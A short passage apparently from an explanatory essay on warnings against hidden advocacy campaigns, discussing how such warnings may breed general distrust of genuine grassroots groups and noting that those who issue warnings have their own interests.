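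Researchers have measured general distrust less than any other side effect. If a warning made people equally suspicious of every group, a hidden campaign would be no worse off than an honest one, and a sponsor who wanted only doubt and delay might benefit. Neither Pfau and colleagues nor Boman showed participants a genuine grassroots group to see whether the warning made them reject it too. A useful test would mix real groups with front groups and count how often people reject the real ones and trust the front groups, just as researchers count both kinds of mistake when testing AI-text detectors.

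People who issue warnings also have their own interests. In Boman's experiment, the warning came from the charity under attack. Kevin O'Leary's unsupported claim about Chinese money in Utah was also a warning about hidden advocacy, and it could have led people to dismiss their neighbours.
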